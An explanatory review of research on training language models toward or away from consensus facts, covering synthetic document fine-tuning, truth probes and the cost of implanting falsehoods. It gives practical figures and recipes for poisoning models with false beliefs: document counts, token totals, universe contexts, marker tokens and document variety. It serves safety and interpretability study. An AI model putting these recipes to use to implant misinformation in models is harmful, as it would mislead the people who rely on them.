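# Is it harder to train a language model away from consensus facts than toward them?

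## What does it mean to train a model toward or away from a consensus fact?

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and it picks up facts from the vast amount of writing its developers train it on. Anyone who has the model's weights (the billions of adjustable numbers inside it) can train it further on text that repeats those facts or contradicts them. For example, recipes mostly give 350°F (177°C) as the temperature for baking a cake, and so does a typical model. A developer might train one copy of that model on thousands more pages that say 350°F, and a second copy on thousands of pages that say 450°F.

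A consensus factual position is a claim that the relevant experts and most reliable sources agree on. The 350°F developer is training toward one, and the 450°F developer is training away from it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, away from the consensus and got it to recommend the wrong temperature. It is less obvious than it looks whether this is harder than training toward the consensus, and in what sense.

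### How further training works

Models learn by guessing the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one). Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program checks how much probability went to the word that actually comes. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the T words of the text:

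L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The program then nudges the weights in whichever direction lowers L, and repeats.

This formula doesn't take into account whether the text is true. Suppose that after "Bake the cake at" the model gives "350" a probability of 0.90 and "450" a probability of 0.01. A page with "350" incurs a loss of about 0.1 on that word, and a page with "450" incurs 4.6. Training pushes up the score of the word that appears in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.10 for the familiar page and 0.99 for the contradicting one, so the false page's push is about ten times as large on the first step. If models do resist falsehoods, the resistance has to come from something other than the loss itself, such as the way the weights store a fact or the amount of other knowledge tied to it.

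Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of next-word training, and for current models it runs to trillions of words. Continued pretraining runs the same procedure on a finished model with new documents, often to bring it up to date. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, targeted dataset, typically questions paired with good answers. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) combines elements of both. Another model writes many news articles, textbook passages and similar documents that all present a chosen claim as true, and researchers then train the model under study on them as if they were ordinary web text. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents, mixed with 40,000 real web pages.

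Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 64 (the narrow dimension they share) have about half a million between them. B starts at zero, so the model begins unchanged. Although LoRA trains fewer weights, *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that it matched full continued pretraining on a one-billion-parameter model once the rank was high enough, at least for questions about the news. Freezing W does not protect the knowledge it stores, because standard LoRA has no mechanism to stop the added part from interfering with that knowledge (*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation*, 2025).

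Knowledge editing changes a fact without training the model on documents. The researcher specifies a substitution, such as changing the best cake temperature from 350°F to 450°F, and an algorithm computes a small change to particular weights that produces the new answer. Because the two methods work differently, a fact that is easy to edit isn't necessarily easy to train away, or vice versa.

### What it means for a model to believe something

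When researchers in this area say that a model believes a fact, they mostly mean something modest. For example, in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) count a model as believing a fact when it behaves as if it does. The word is best taken as shorthand for a measurable pattern: what the model asserts, uses in its reasoning, defends under challenge and represents internally as true.

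Is there a single pattern there to measure? Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this directly. They put 16 differently worded requests to each model about each of 500 cases, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then checked whether one hidden number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. For the most capable models it ranked the remaining answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time, and for weaker models it did much worse. The probabilities that capable models state outright turned out to be fairly good readings of the hidden number. (These were judgements under uncertainty by models that nobody had just retrained. A model with a freshly implanted falsehood could easily be less coherent.)

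Philosophers have been more cautious. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, accept that models may have degrees of confidence but doubt that current experimental techniques track them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria that an internal representation must meet to count usefully as a belief, and acknowledge that models may contain nothing that meets them. Researchers can still measure the pattern despite these doubts, but the doubts are reasons to measure it in several ways.

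The simplest way to test whether a model holds a claim is to ask an open question and have a person or another model grade the answer. The question can also be indirect. For example, Slocum and colleagues asked for an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. But a model that is playing along gives the same answer as a model that holds the claim. Sutradhar and Roger found that when an ordinary model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source, and they scored such answers as failures.

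Multiple-choice questions allow a finer measurement because the researcher can look up the probability the model gives each option, not just the one it picks. The usual measure is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two rival answers, which is positive when the first answer is more probable and negative when the second is. If the model gives 350°F a probability of 0.90 and 450°F a probability of 0.01, the log-odds are ln 90, or about 4.5. If training on false pages changes those probabilities to 0.30 and 0.60, the log-odds fall to ln 0.5, or about −0.7.

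The logarithm matters most near certainty. With only two possible answers, a model that gives the true one 99% and a model that gives it 99.9% will look identical in conversation. But their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9, a gap as large as the one between 50% and 91% confidence. The prior log-odds, measured before the new training begins, therefore show how far training has to shift a model before its answer changes, which can't be determined from the answer alone.

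A truth probe bypasses the answer and looks inside. As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. The researcher records these for many sentences already labelled true or false and fits a simple classifier to them. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, the probability that a sentence is true is

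p(true) = σ(w · h)

where h is the list of activations with the average subtracted, w is a list of learned weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Slocum and colleagues fitted such a probe on general knowledge and then applied it to the implanted claim. They counted the implant as successful when the probe labelled the false statement true and the original fact false. The method earns its keep because, as *Not One Belief* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work, a model may encode the right answer while giving a wrong one. A model that has learned to say 450°F could still be doing exactly that.

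Probes seem to pick up more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared published probes with a classifier that saw only the words. After training on sentences about which country a city is in, the word-only classifier scored 0.50, which is chance, on negated sentences about Spanish vocabulary, while the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. But Poulis and colleagues found that in the early layers of one Llama model, a probe fitted on plain statements got nearly every negated statement backwards. Probes also became unreliable when judging a sentence required counting or arithmetic. They work best on simple recall, which is what most consensus facts in these experiments require.

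### Consensus, truth and frequency

A model that keeps answering 350°F despite training against it might be retaining the truth, the expert consensus, or the most frequent claim in its training text. For cake temperatures these are all the same, so we can't tell from this example which one the model is retaining.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of the training data. It suggests that next-word training would produce this signal because false statements tend to appear together. In a set of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that registers one falsehood can therefore better predict what comes next. On this account, a truth probe may partly measure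 agreement with the majority of the training data. A shift in its reading after training shows that the model's internal sorting has changed, but not that the model ever sorted statements by truth.

The most frequent claim differs from the true one most visibly in popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA, a widely used test, consists of questions that invite these misconceptions. *DISCO* (2025) gives the example of asking which company makes the objectively best razor a man can get. Models often answer "Gillette", probably because of the advertising slogan, when the right reply is that no objective answer exists. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models at many points during pretraining on misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The models switched back and forth between plausible-sounding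 answers and true ones, and more pretraining did not steadily make them more accurate.

A recent event may not appear in a model's training text at all. Indonesia joined the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, after some models' training text ends, so those models have nothing to unlearn. Slocum and colleagues therefore treat false claims about such events as a separate category from claims that contradict the training data.

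Other facts have changed, and most or all of the available text still gives the old version. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked a Llama 2 model who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. It named Tom Wolf, who had left office, instead of Josh Shapiro. They also found that models have an internal signal of whether a fact has probably changed since training, and that this signal is nearly independent of the one for correctness, so a truth probe can miss it.

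Consensus can also diverge from the truth, or not exist at all. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) examined the literature on high-temperature superconductivity and found that the favoured explanation differed between families of materials and changed over the decades. Claims with a settled expert view are better test cases. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, where consensus is strong and contrary myths are well catalogued.

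Which claims are hard to train away depends on which of the three a model tracks. If truth makes a claim persist, myths should be easy to correct and facts hard to corrupt. If frequency does, a sufficiently common myth would be as hard to correct as 350°F is to replace with 450°F, and teaching a model a new governor's name would count as training against what it has learned, even though the new name is the consensus answer.

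### Three meanings of "harder"

"Harder" can mean that the change takes more training. The 450°F developer might need more documents, or more passes over them, before the model switches its answer. This is the most natural reading and the one log-odds suit best.

"Harder" can also mean that the change goes less deep. The model might say 450°F when asked but still write recipes and oven manuals as if cakes bake at 350°F. Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how far an implanted claim carries over into related tasks, withstands challenge and resembles ordinary knowledge inside the model. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) report a shallow change in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They measured a model's current year in two ways: by asking for it, and by finding where the model switches from past to present or future tense in sentences that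 begin "In 1960 there" or "In 2040 there". Naming a different year in the prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of trials, which would make the update look easy if that were the only test, but it changed the year implied by the verbs in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on text with shifted dates brought the verbs to the target year in only one model out of eight.

Finally, the change might do more damage to the rest of the model. The LessWrong post *what happens when you train models on false facts* used a truth probe to score 40 obvious truths and falsehoods before and after fine-tuning a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the average gap between the scores for truths and falsehoods was 0.88. Training on each of three sets of false documents cut the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78, while training on two neutral datasets did not change it. But training on a set of mathematics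 problems, which contained no false claims, cut it to 0.75, so some of the loss may come from unusual text rather than from falsehood.

The amount of training needed to implant a falsehood, how deeply it is implanted, and how much it harms the model's other knowledge can vary separately. A falsehood might take very few documents to implant and still be shallow, or it might go deep and make the model worse at telling true from false on other subjects.

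The hypothesis is that, for the same amount and kind of text, a model is harder to train away from a consensus fact than toward one, in at least one of these senses. If so, training misinformation into a model would take a lot of resources, and understanding why facts persist might help developers make good behaviour persist too.

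## How can the cost of the two directions be compared fairly?

Giving the 350°F and 450°F developers the same number of pages and comparing how much their models change would tell us very little, because a model near certainty has almost no room for reinforcement. This is called the ceiling problem. If the model already gives 350°F a probability of 0.99, more pages with that figure can raise its probability by at most 0.01, while the probability of 450°F has room to rise by at least 0.99. The 450°F model will almost certainly change more, so a comparison that ignores the ceiling will make falsehoods look easy to teach even if the model strongly resists them.

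One common way to make the comparison fair is to divide each shift by the room available in that direction. A rise from 0.99 to 0.995 and a fall from 0.99 to 0.495 then both count as half of the possible change. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) is an example. Models in the study received matched good and bad news about patients, and the bad news moved the predicted risk further than the good news did, by 4.8 percentage points when the evidence was subtle and by 19.7 when it was strong. Unequal room helped to explain the gap for subtle evidence but not the gap for strong evidence, so at least some of the asymmetry was real.

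Those models were given the news in their prompts, not trained on it. In training, as the probability a model assigns to a claim approaches 1, it has less room to rise, and each page of training text also changes the model less.

### What the loss does on its own

A toy model gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose the whole model is a single adjustable number z, the log-odds of the claim in the training text, so that the claim's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The push toward the claim is again proportional to 1 − p, so gradient descent, as this nudging of weights is called, moves z at the speed

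dz/dt = 1 − p = 1/(1 + e^z)

where t is the amount of training. Rearranging gives dt = (1 + e^z) dz, and adding up the steps gives

training needed = change in z + change in e^z

The term e^z is the odds, p/(1 − p). It barely matters while the claim is improbable and dominates once the claim is probable.

| Change in p | Change in z | Change in e^z | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.5 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
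| 0.5 to 0.99 | 4.6 | 98 | 103 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 2.3 | 900 | 902 |

Bringing a disbelieved claim to even odds takes 5.6 units of training. The same amount would raise a claim's probability from 0.99 to about 0.9905. The training needed to reach even odds grows slowly as the starting probability falls. A claim that starts at one in a thousand needs 7.9 units, and one that starts at one in a million needs 14.8.

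The 902 reflects the ceiling problem again, this time in units of training, so it isn't evidence that consensus facts are hard to train toward in any interesting sense. The loss alone doesn't make a disbelieved claim harder to train, and this doesn't depend on using plain gradient descent. Many of these experiments use AdamW, a training algorithm that rescales each weight's nudge by the size of its recent nudges. If that made z move at a constant speed, the three steps would take 4.6, 4.6 and 2.3 units of training, and starting from disbelief would still require no extra training.

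Resistance can still come from what the toy model leaves out. In a network with weights θ, the speed becomes

dz/dt = ‖∂z/∂θ‖² · (1 − p) + (effect of all the other text in the training mix)

The first factor measures how far a small change in the weights can move the answer. It could differ from claim to claim because the same weights store many facts. If it is smaller for claims that contradict what the model has learned, those claims will take longer to teach.

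The last term covers competing text. Suppose a share s of the pages about cakes say 450°F and the rest say 350°F. The toy equation becomes

dz/dt = s(1 − p) − (1 − s)p = s − p

so the probability of 450°F settles at s and stays there, however long the training continues. A developer whose cake pages are 60% false ends up with a model that gives the false answer a probability of 0.6.

The effect of related knowledge is harder to put into an equation, and it could make a fact either harder or easier to change. A model that has learned a lot about ovens and batter knows many facts that fit badly with 450°F, which might leave the new answer poorly supported. But *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that, among facts models already answered correctly, fine-tuning on other facts was more likely to corrupt the popular, well-connected ones. This corruption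 was a side effect, not the result of training against those facts, but it is a reason not to assume that connections to other knowledge protect a fact.

### Do confident beliefs move more easily?

The LessWrong study that used a truth probe to score obvious truths and falsehoods also tested whether a strong prior makes a belief harder to change. Its author fine-tuned two Llama 3 models, with three and eight billion parameters, on three false claims: wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and mathematical expressions whose results depend on where you are. Each claim had 60 test statements: twenty that would be more likely if the claim were true (for the planet, one was that school science curricula had changed in 2025), twenty negations of those, and twenty unrelated statements. Across both models and all three claims, this gave 360 before-and-after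 measurements of belief.

Among the related statements, those with starting probabilities near 0 rose most and those near 1 fell most, while those near 0.5 shifted less. The Spearman rank correlation between a statement's starting probability and its shift averaged −0.67 for the consequences and −0.39 for their negations. The author concluded that extreme confidence does not mean stability.

The measurements don't establish that one direction is harder than the other. Part of the pattern may arise because a statement with a probability of 0.95 can fall a long way but rise by only 0.05, so any large move from an extreme has to go toward the middle. The author also plotted the shifts in log-odds, which removes this limit but magnifies changes near certainty.

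Regression to the mean is another suspect. A probe's scores contain error, and statements with extreme scores are disproportionately those whose error happened to point outward, so a second measurement will tend to be less extreme even if nothing has changed. The shift is the second score minus the first, which puts the first score on both sides of the correlation with opposite signs. If training only added noise, leaving the scores equally spread out and correlated at r with their old values, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between starting point and shift would be

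−√((1 − r)/2)

With r = 0.7 this comes to −0.39, the same as the figure for the negations. To get −0.67, r would have to be about 0.1, which would mean that training had scrambled the scores almost completely. So regression to the mean could explain all of the weaker result but probably not all of the stronger one. The unrelated statements showed no systematic trend, which is also evidence against a pure noise explanation, unless training adds more noise to statements close to the training topic.

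The more serious objection is that a larger shift doesn't necessarily produce a stronger belief. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the probability of the false cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while that of the dwarf planet claim rose from 0.85 to 0.94. The cake claim moved four times as far but still ended slightly below even odds. Its larger shift roughly matches the toy model, in which low starting points get the largest push. The amount of training data also differed, with 40,000 documents for the cake and 60,000 for the planet.

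Tian and Rizoiu (2026) provide a cleaner case in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained small models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and tracked the margin between the two answers, which is the log-probability of the false capital minus that of the true one. At a medium dose, their smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. The average margin in those 15 cases had moved from −18.4 to −0.15, while in the 18 cases that flipped it had moved from −16.4 to +0.30. The facts that survived had moved slightly further than those that flipped, and apparently survived because they had started further from zero. A correlation between starting point and shift can't detect this modest form of stability.

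*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) provides better evidence against the idea that a strong prior protects a belief. It scores each belief by the log-odds of the true answer against a chosen false one. After the same training schedule, concrete, high-frequency facts had more negative scores than specialised or time-specific ones. Extra room to fall can't easily explain this, because the common facts ended up further towards the false answer. But the false answers probably differed in plausibility, and those paired with common facts may have been more plausible.

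So training can greatly change a model's belief in well-established facts, but that doesn't settle whether overturning them takes little training. To find out, we need to measure how much training each one takes from a known starting point.

### Designs that would make the comparison fair

The two sets of documents should come from one generator and differ only in the claim. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for 12 news events where a Qwen model strongly preferred the true outcome, but they used them to study misbehaviour after training, not how much training each direction takes. Similarly, when Slocum and colleagues looked for signs of falsehood inside a model, they implanted 20 true facts alongside 20 false ones so that a probe could not succeed merely by recognising machine-written text.

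Without a matched control, a drop in performance caused by further training in general can be mistaken for an effect of training on false statements. Tian and Rizoiu trained a nine-billion-parameter model on statements that Beijing is the capital of Spain, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.4 percentage points. The score of a copy trained on matching statements that Madrid is the capital fell by 4.1 points.

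Matched wording still leaves the two claims starting from different places, so researchers also need to group claims by prior log-odds. Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 false claims into four levels of plausibility, down to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and found that a claim's prior probability predicted fairly well how successfully they could implant it. A comparison of the two directions could go one step further and use only claims that the model disbelieves. Take surprising truths to which the model gives a probability of 0.01, and falsehoods to which it also gives 0.01, and train both up to 0.5. Neither group is anywhere near a ceiling. If the falsehoods still needed more documents, the extra cost could not come from the prior alone. (The price is that this leaves out facts like 350°F, which the model already holds.)

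Learning any new claim takes some training, so claims about invented subjects can serve as a baseline. In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) taught models 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more, which either contradicted known facts or concerned invented subjects, such as the mother tongue of a fictitious Sylvan Myrthil. When they updated all the weights and trained until the new facts had stuck, the contradicting facts took twice as many passes through the data. This is some of the most direct evidence that contradicting a known fact takes extra training, but it comes from GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are old and weak models. It also compares contradicting facts only with new ones, so it doesn't show how much training it takes to reinforce a known fact. An invented answer should also start at about the same probability as the contradicting one, because otherwise one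 probability has to rise further than the other.

The baseline also has to match in other ways. In *From Memorization to Absorption*, Hou, An and colleagues (2026) made one benchmark of facts that a small Qwen model had not learned and another of facts that contradicted what it had learned. After training with an existing method called Self-Tuning, the model correctly answered 55% of simple questions on the first benchmark and 35% on the second. With their own method, which adds reinforcement learning, the figures were 52% and 55%, so the apparent penalty for contradiction depends on the training method. The first benchmark also draws on 776 real documents and the second on 252 rewritten ones, so it isn't clear how much of the gap under Self-Tuning came from contradiction.

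Researchers should also train at several doses and record the dose at which each claim crosses a fixed threshold, such as even odds. A single dose can easily be uninformative. In Tian and Rizoiu's two smallest models, 500 false statements per country flipped 54.5% of the facts and 1,000 flipped all of them, so results from the higher dose alone would not show which facts were harder to change.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) treats the learning of a fact as an event that happens at some point in training, and applies survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use for the time until a patient relapses or recovers. The method suits this kind of data because it includes facts that never flip, counting each as having lasted at least as long as the training did. An average over only the facts that did flip would leave out the most resistant ones.

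Another way to avoid the ceiling is to implant a falsehood first and then train the truth back in. A model that now says 450°F has room to move toward 350°F, so researchers can count the documents needed in each direction. The comparison is still uneven, because the model learned the original fact from a vast amount of pretraining text and the false one from a short period of fine-tuning. If restoring the truth takes few documents, that might only mean the falsehood was shallowly implanted.

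Finally, reinforcement may make a fact harder to overturn even when it doesn't change the model's answers. To test this, researchers can train one copy of the model on extra true pages and a second copy on the same number of neutral pages, then train both on false pages until their answers flip. The number of extra false pages the first copy needs measures the effect of the reinforcement. In the toy model, this effect is small. Raising a claim from 0.99 to 0.999 takes 902 units, but increases the number of units needed to overturn it only from 5.6 to 7.9. The effect might be larger in a real model if extra true pages also tie the fact to other knowledge.

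There is some evidence that models can give near-identical answers despite large differences of this kind. Tian and Rizoiu gave true statements to models that had previously learned false capitals and to models that never had. Both groups then preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons, but the median margin in its favour was 4.5 to 5.1 in the first group and 12.9 to 16.8 in the second. When told to use the false capital in a guessing game, the models that had previously learned it did so on 125 of 165 boards, and the others did so on 72.

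### The closest comparison so far

Non-exhaustive searches up to December 2026 found no study that measures how much training each direction takes from matched starting points to a fixed threshold. The closest is an experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, who continued training two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 465 true statements about the capital of each of 43 countries. For 11 of the countries, they added as many as 1,000 more statements each. One copy of each model got true additions and another got false ones, in the same positions and from the same templates. They then measured each copy's preference for the false capital on a scale from 0 to 1.

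In the smaller model, this preference rose from 0.17 with 100 false statements per country to 0.61 with 1,000, but stayed between 0.05 and 0.09 in the copies that received true statements. The larger model was tested only with 500 and 1,000 statements per country, the two largest amounts. Its preference rose from 0.43 to 0.57 with false statements and stayed below 0.003 with true ones.

False statements appeared to have a large effect, but the results can't show whether the extra true statements had any. The truthful copies' scores were already so close to the minimum that they had almost no room to fall. They would have barely changed whether the extra true statements were useless or had made the facts much harder to overturn.

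The false copies are more informative. Against 465 true statements, 100 false ones make up 18% of what the model reads about a country's capital, and 1,000 make up 68%. The smaller model's preferences of 0.17 and 0.61 are close to those shares, which is what we would expect if competing text were the main source of resistance. The larger model's preferences of 0.43 and 0.57 are somewhat further below its shares of 52% and 68%. That gap may be a small sign of resistance from what the model had already learned, or it may mean nothing. The preference score averages over word pieces, so it doesn't correspond exactly to the probability in the toy model, and because it compares only two named answers, it can exaggerate the strength of a model's preference. To measure the other direction, someone would have to train all the truthful copies on false statements and check whether those that had seen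 1,000 extra true statements took longer to switch to the false answer than those that had seen 100.

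## How much training does a model need before it holds a claim it disbelieved?

Training on 2,000 to 10,000 short documents is usually enough to get Llama 3.3 70B to start asserting a false claim. That is one to five million tokens, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. Claims that contradict basic science need more documents, and even after 40,000 the model can sometimes still pick out the falsehood when asked to look for one.

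These figures come from Slocum and colleagues, who built on the version of synthetic document fine-tuning that Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) described in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. The measurements of how much training is needed cover only false claims, so they show how that amount varies with plausibility, but not how it compares with the amount needed to teach a surprising truth.

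### Writing a world in which the claim is true

Wang and colleagues begin with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake example, bakers in this world preheat the oven to 450°F and put frozen butter in the batter. The description also settles questions the claim raises, so that the documents don't contradict one another. If the claim is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, for example, the documents need to agree on whether a year on Earth is still the same length. A second description covers the real world, and the researchers generate their test questions from both.

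A language model then draws up a list of key facts from the universe context. For each fact, it brainstorms types of document that might mention it, plans specific documents of each type, writes several versions of each, and critiques and revises them all. The model under study then trains on the revised documents.

Slocum and colleagues started every document with a short marker, which they left out of the loss, and mixed in an equal number of web pages. Without these steps, the model tends to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations. For example, one model that had learned a false success story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, cited the story when asked a general question about how US regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases. The marker seems to act as a cue for when to raise the subject, so the model can learn the claim without mentioning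 it everywhere.

It matters a lot whether the documents are consistent with the universe context and state the claim clearly, and much less whether they look real. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the model's belief in the claims hardly changed. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests. There is no sign in these experiments that a claim that goes against expert opinion needs expert backing.

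Wang and colleagues learned partly by accident how much consistency matters. They first reported that the revision step greatly increased belief, then discovered that a bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. They also compared synthetic documents with real news articles about true events that happened after the model's training text ended. The model learned the events about equally well from the same number of tokens of either kind, so the amount of synthetic text it needs is probably a reasonable guide to how much real text would have the same effect.

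### Documents, tokens and repetition

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The models typically began to believe the false claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. At 10,000, if the claim was at least conceivable, they mostly gave the false answer to both open questions and multiple-choice questions that included the true answer. For claims that contradict basic knowledge, belief kept growing up to 40,000 documents. Scores also kept rising up to 40,000 on the hardest test, in which the model reads the true and false universe contexts side by side and judges which is more likely.

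Less plausible claims need more training even in the toy model, which has no resistance built in, so the extra documents aren't necessarily a sign of resistance. In the toy model, raising a claim's probability from 0.3 to 0.5 takes 1.4 units of training, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 5.6, four times as much. The step from 10,000 to 40,000 documents is also fourfold, so different starting points alone could account for a gap of that size. The measurements also give only a rough threshold for any single claim, because each dose is four or five times the one before.

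Variety in the training documents matters more for implausible claims. Slocum and colleagues held the number of training steps fixed and reduced the number of unique documents, so that a model might see 2,000 documents twenty times each instead of 40,000 documents once. This made little difference for the more plausible claims but made training less effective for implausible ones. For one implausible claim, about programmers' comments that tell the reader to ignore the code below, the share of the model's answers consistent with the claim fell from 80% to 50%.

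In a related experiment, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. More prompts made little difference to how models answered direct questions, but models trained on more varied text were much more likely to apply the claim to related problems. Repetition seems to be enough to teach an answer, but a model seems to need many different contexts to connect that answer to the rest of what it knows. This would explain why low variety hurt training most for claims that conflict with a lot of other knowledge.

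Højmark and Scheurer (2026), who use the method at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, report needing a similar amount of data in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. They get good results from about 9,600 documents averaging 2,100 tokens. That is 20.5 million tokens in total, close to the 20 million in 40,000 documents of 500 tokens. They kept this total fixed and compared one, three, five and seven passes through the data. Three passes often gave the best recall and the largest change in behaviour, even though the model saw fewer unique documents than with one pass.

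How much training a model needs depends on both the claim and how much of the model is free to change. Slocum and colleagues usually trained LoRA matrices of rank 64. When they cut the rank to 1, a single pass through 40,000 documents worked much less well, but ten passes restored strong belief. Wang and colleagues found that updating all the weights of Llama 3.3 70B implanted egregious falsehoods better than LoRA did.

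Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in models with between one billion and 72 billion parameters, and the larger models believed them at least as strongly as the smaller ones. Wang and colleagues likewise found roughly constant belief in egregious falsehoods across three Claude models of increasing capability. Larger models have usually learned more, which could make them harder to mislead, but Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models also generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning data. That would offset any extra resistance, at least in models up to the capability of GPT-4.1, the strongest they tested.

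### How well a model's prior predicts success

Slocum and colleagues tried two ways of predicting which of their 24 false claims would take hold. They first asked the untrained model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10, but these ratings were a fairly weak predictor. The log-probability the model assigned to the false answers on multiple-choice questions was a much better one. On most tests, an S-shaped curve fitted to these log-probabilities accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between claims (r² near 0.6).

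The loss alone would produce this pattern, without any special resistance to falsehood. In the toy model, 5.6 units of training raise a claim's probability from 0.3 to 0.79, or from 0.01 to 0.5. The same amount raises a one-in-a-million claim to only about one in 3,700. That claim has moved furthest in log-odds but is still far from being the model's answer. Success after a fixed amount of training should therefore depend on the starting probability. The experiment shows that prior log-odds matter in practice, and that a model's stated opinion of a claim is a poor substitute for them.

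Some of the other 40% is presumably noise, since there are only 24 claims and each has its own set of documents. Some may depend on how many other facts a claim contradicts. A false election date and a false law of gravity could start with the same probability, but the false law would also contradict facts about planetary orbits. Nobody has yet separated these effects by comparing claims that start with equal log-odds but contradict different numbers of facts.

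### Unknown truths are slow to learn too

In an influential earlier experiment, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google model, on short factual questions with correct answers (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024). Before training, they sampled the model's answers to each question and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. The model learned the unknown facts substantially more slowly than those it already knew. This result is easy to misread as evidence that models resist what they don't already believe.

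All of these answers were true, so falsehood can't explain the delay. Much of the delay comes from how probable the model found each answer before training. A model that already knows a fact has little to learn from the example except the format of the answer, whereas training has to raise the probability of an unknown fact from a low level. Training toward consensus was therefore slow in this experiment, because the model hadn't already learned the consensus answer.

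The unknown group probably also mixed facts on which the model had no confident answer with facts on which it was confidently wrong. Only the second kind involves contradiction. Clemente and colleagues separated the two and found that contradicting facts took twice as much training. Their result is therefore still better evidence than PaLM 2's slower learning of unknown facts that contradiction increases the training needed.

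### How deeply the claims take hold

Plausible and implausible claims differ more clearly in how deeply the model believes them than in how much training they need. Slocum and colleagues tested each implanted claim in several ways after training on the full 40,000 documents. The table summarises the results for their four classes of claim.

| Class of false claim | Example | Used in related tasks? | Survives challenge? | Can an adversarial probe detect it? |
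|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes, but often plausible beforehand | Mostly | No |
| Event before the training text ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Yes | Mostly | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
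| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Unevenly | Often not | Yes |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and implanted the claim that they hadn't happened. The untrained model often already assigned that claim a higher probability than the truth.

The researchers tested whether models would apply a claim without being told to by setting practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a cake recipe. They also asked about the claim's consequences, such as safety rules in bakery kitchens, and requested rough numerical estimates that depended on it. In most cases the trained models relied on the false claim throughout. One model trained on the false law of gravity used it when estimating the chance of finding planets around other stars.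 AlphaEdit, a method that edits the weights directly, did poorly on the same tests.

Results for smaller models are less consistent. In the Llama 3 probe experiments in *what happens when you train models on false facts*, the three-billion-parameter model's average probability for consequences of the false cake instructions rose by 0.27. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the false instructions themselves became much more probable, but the average for their consequences fell by 0.02, so the model had apparently learned the new claim without its implications.

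Højmark and Scheurer describe a similar problem in practice. Their models often recalled an implanted fact when asked about it but ignored it during a task where it was relevant. For example, documents explaining that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not change how the model rewrites a particular kind of software, but documents about that kind of software would. The team had more success when it removed the marker, left out the web pages in some experiments, and wrote documents that resembled the test. These changes make the fact more prominent but don't necessarily make the model more convinced of it.

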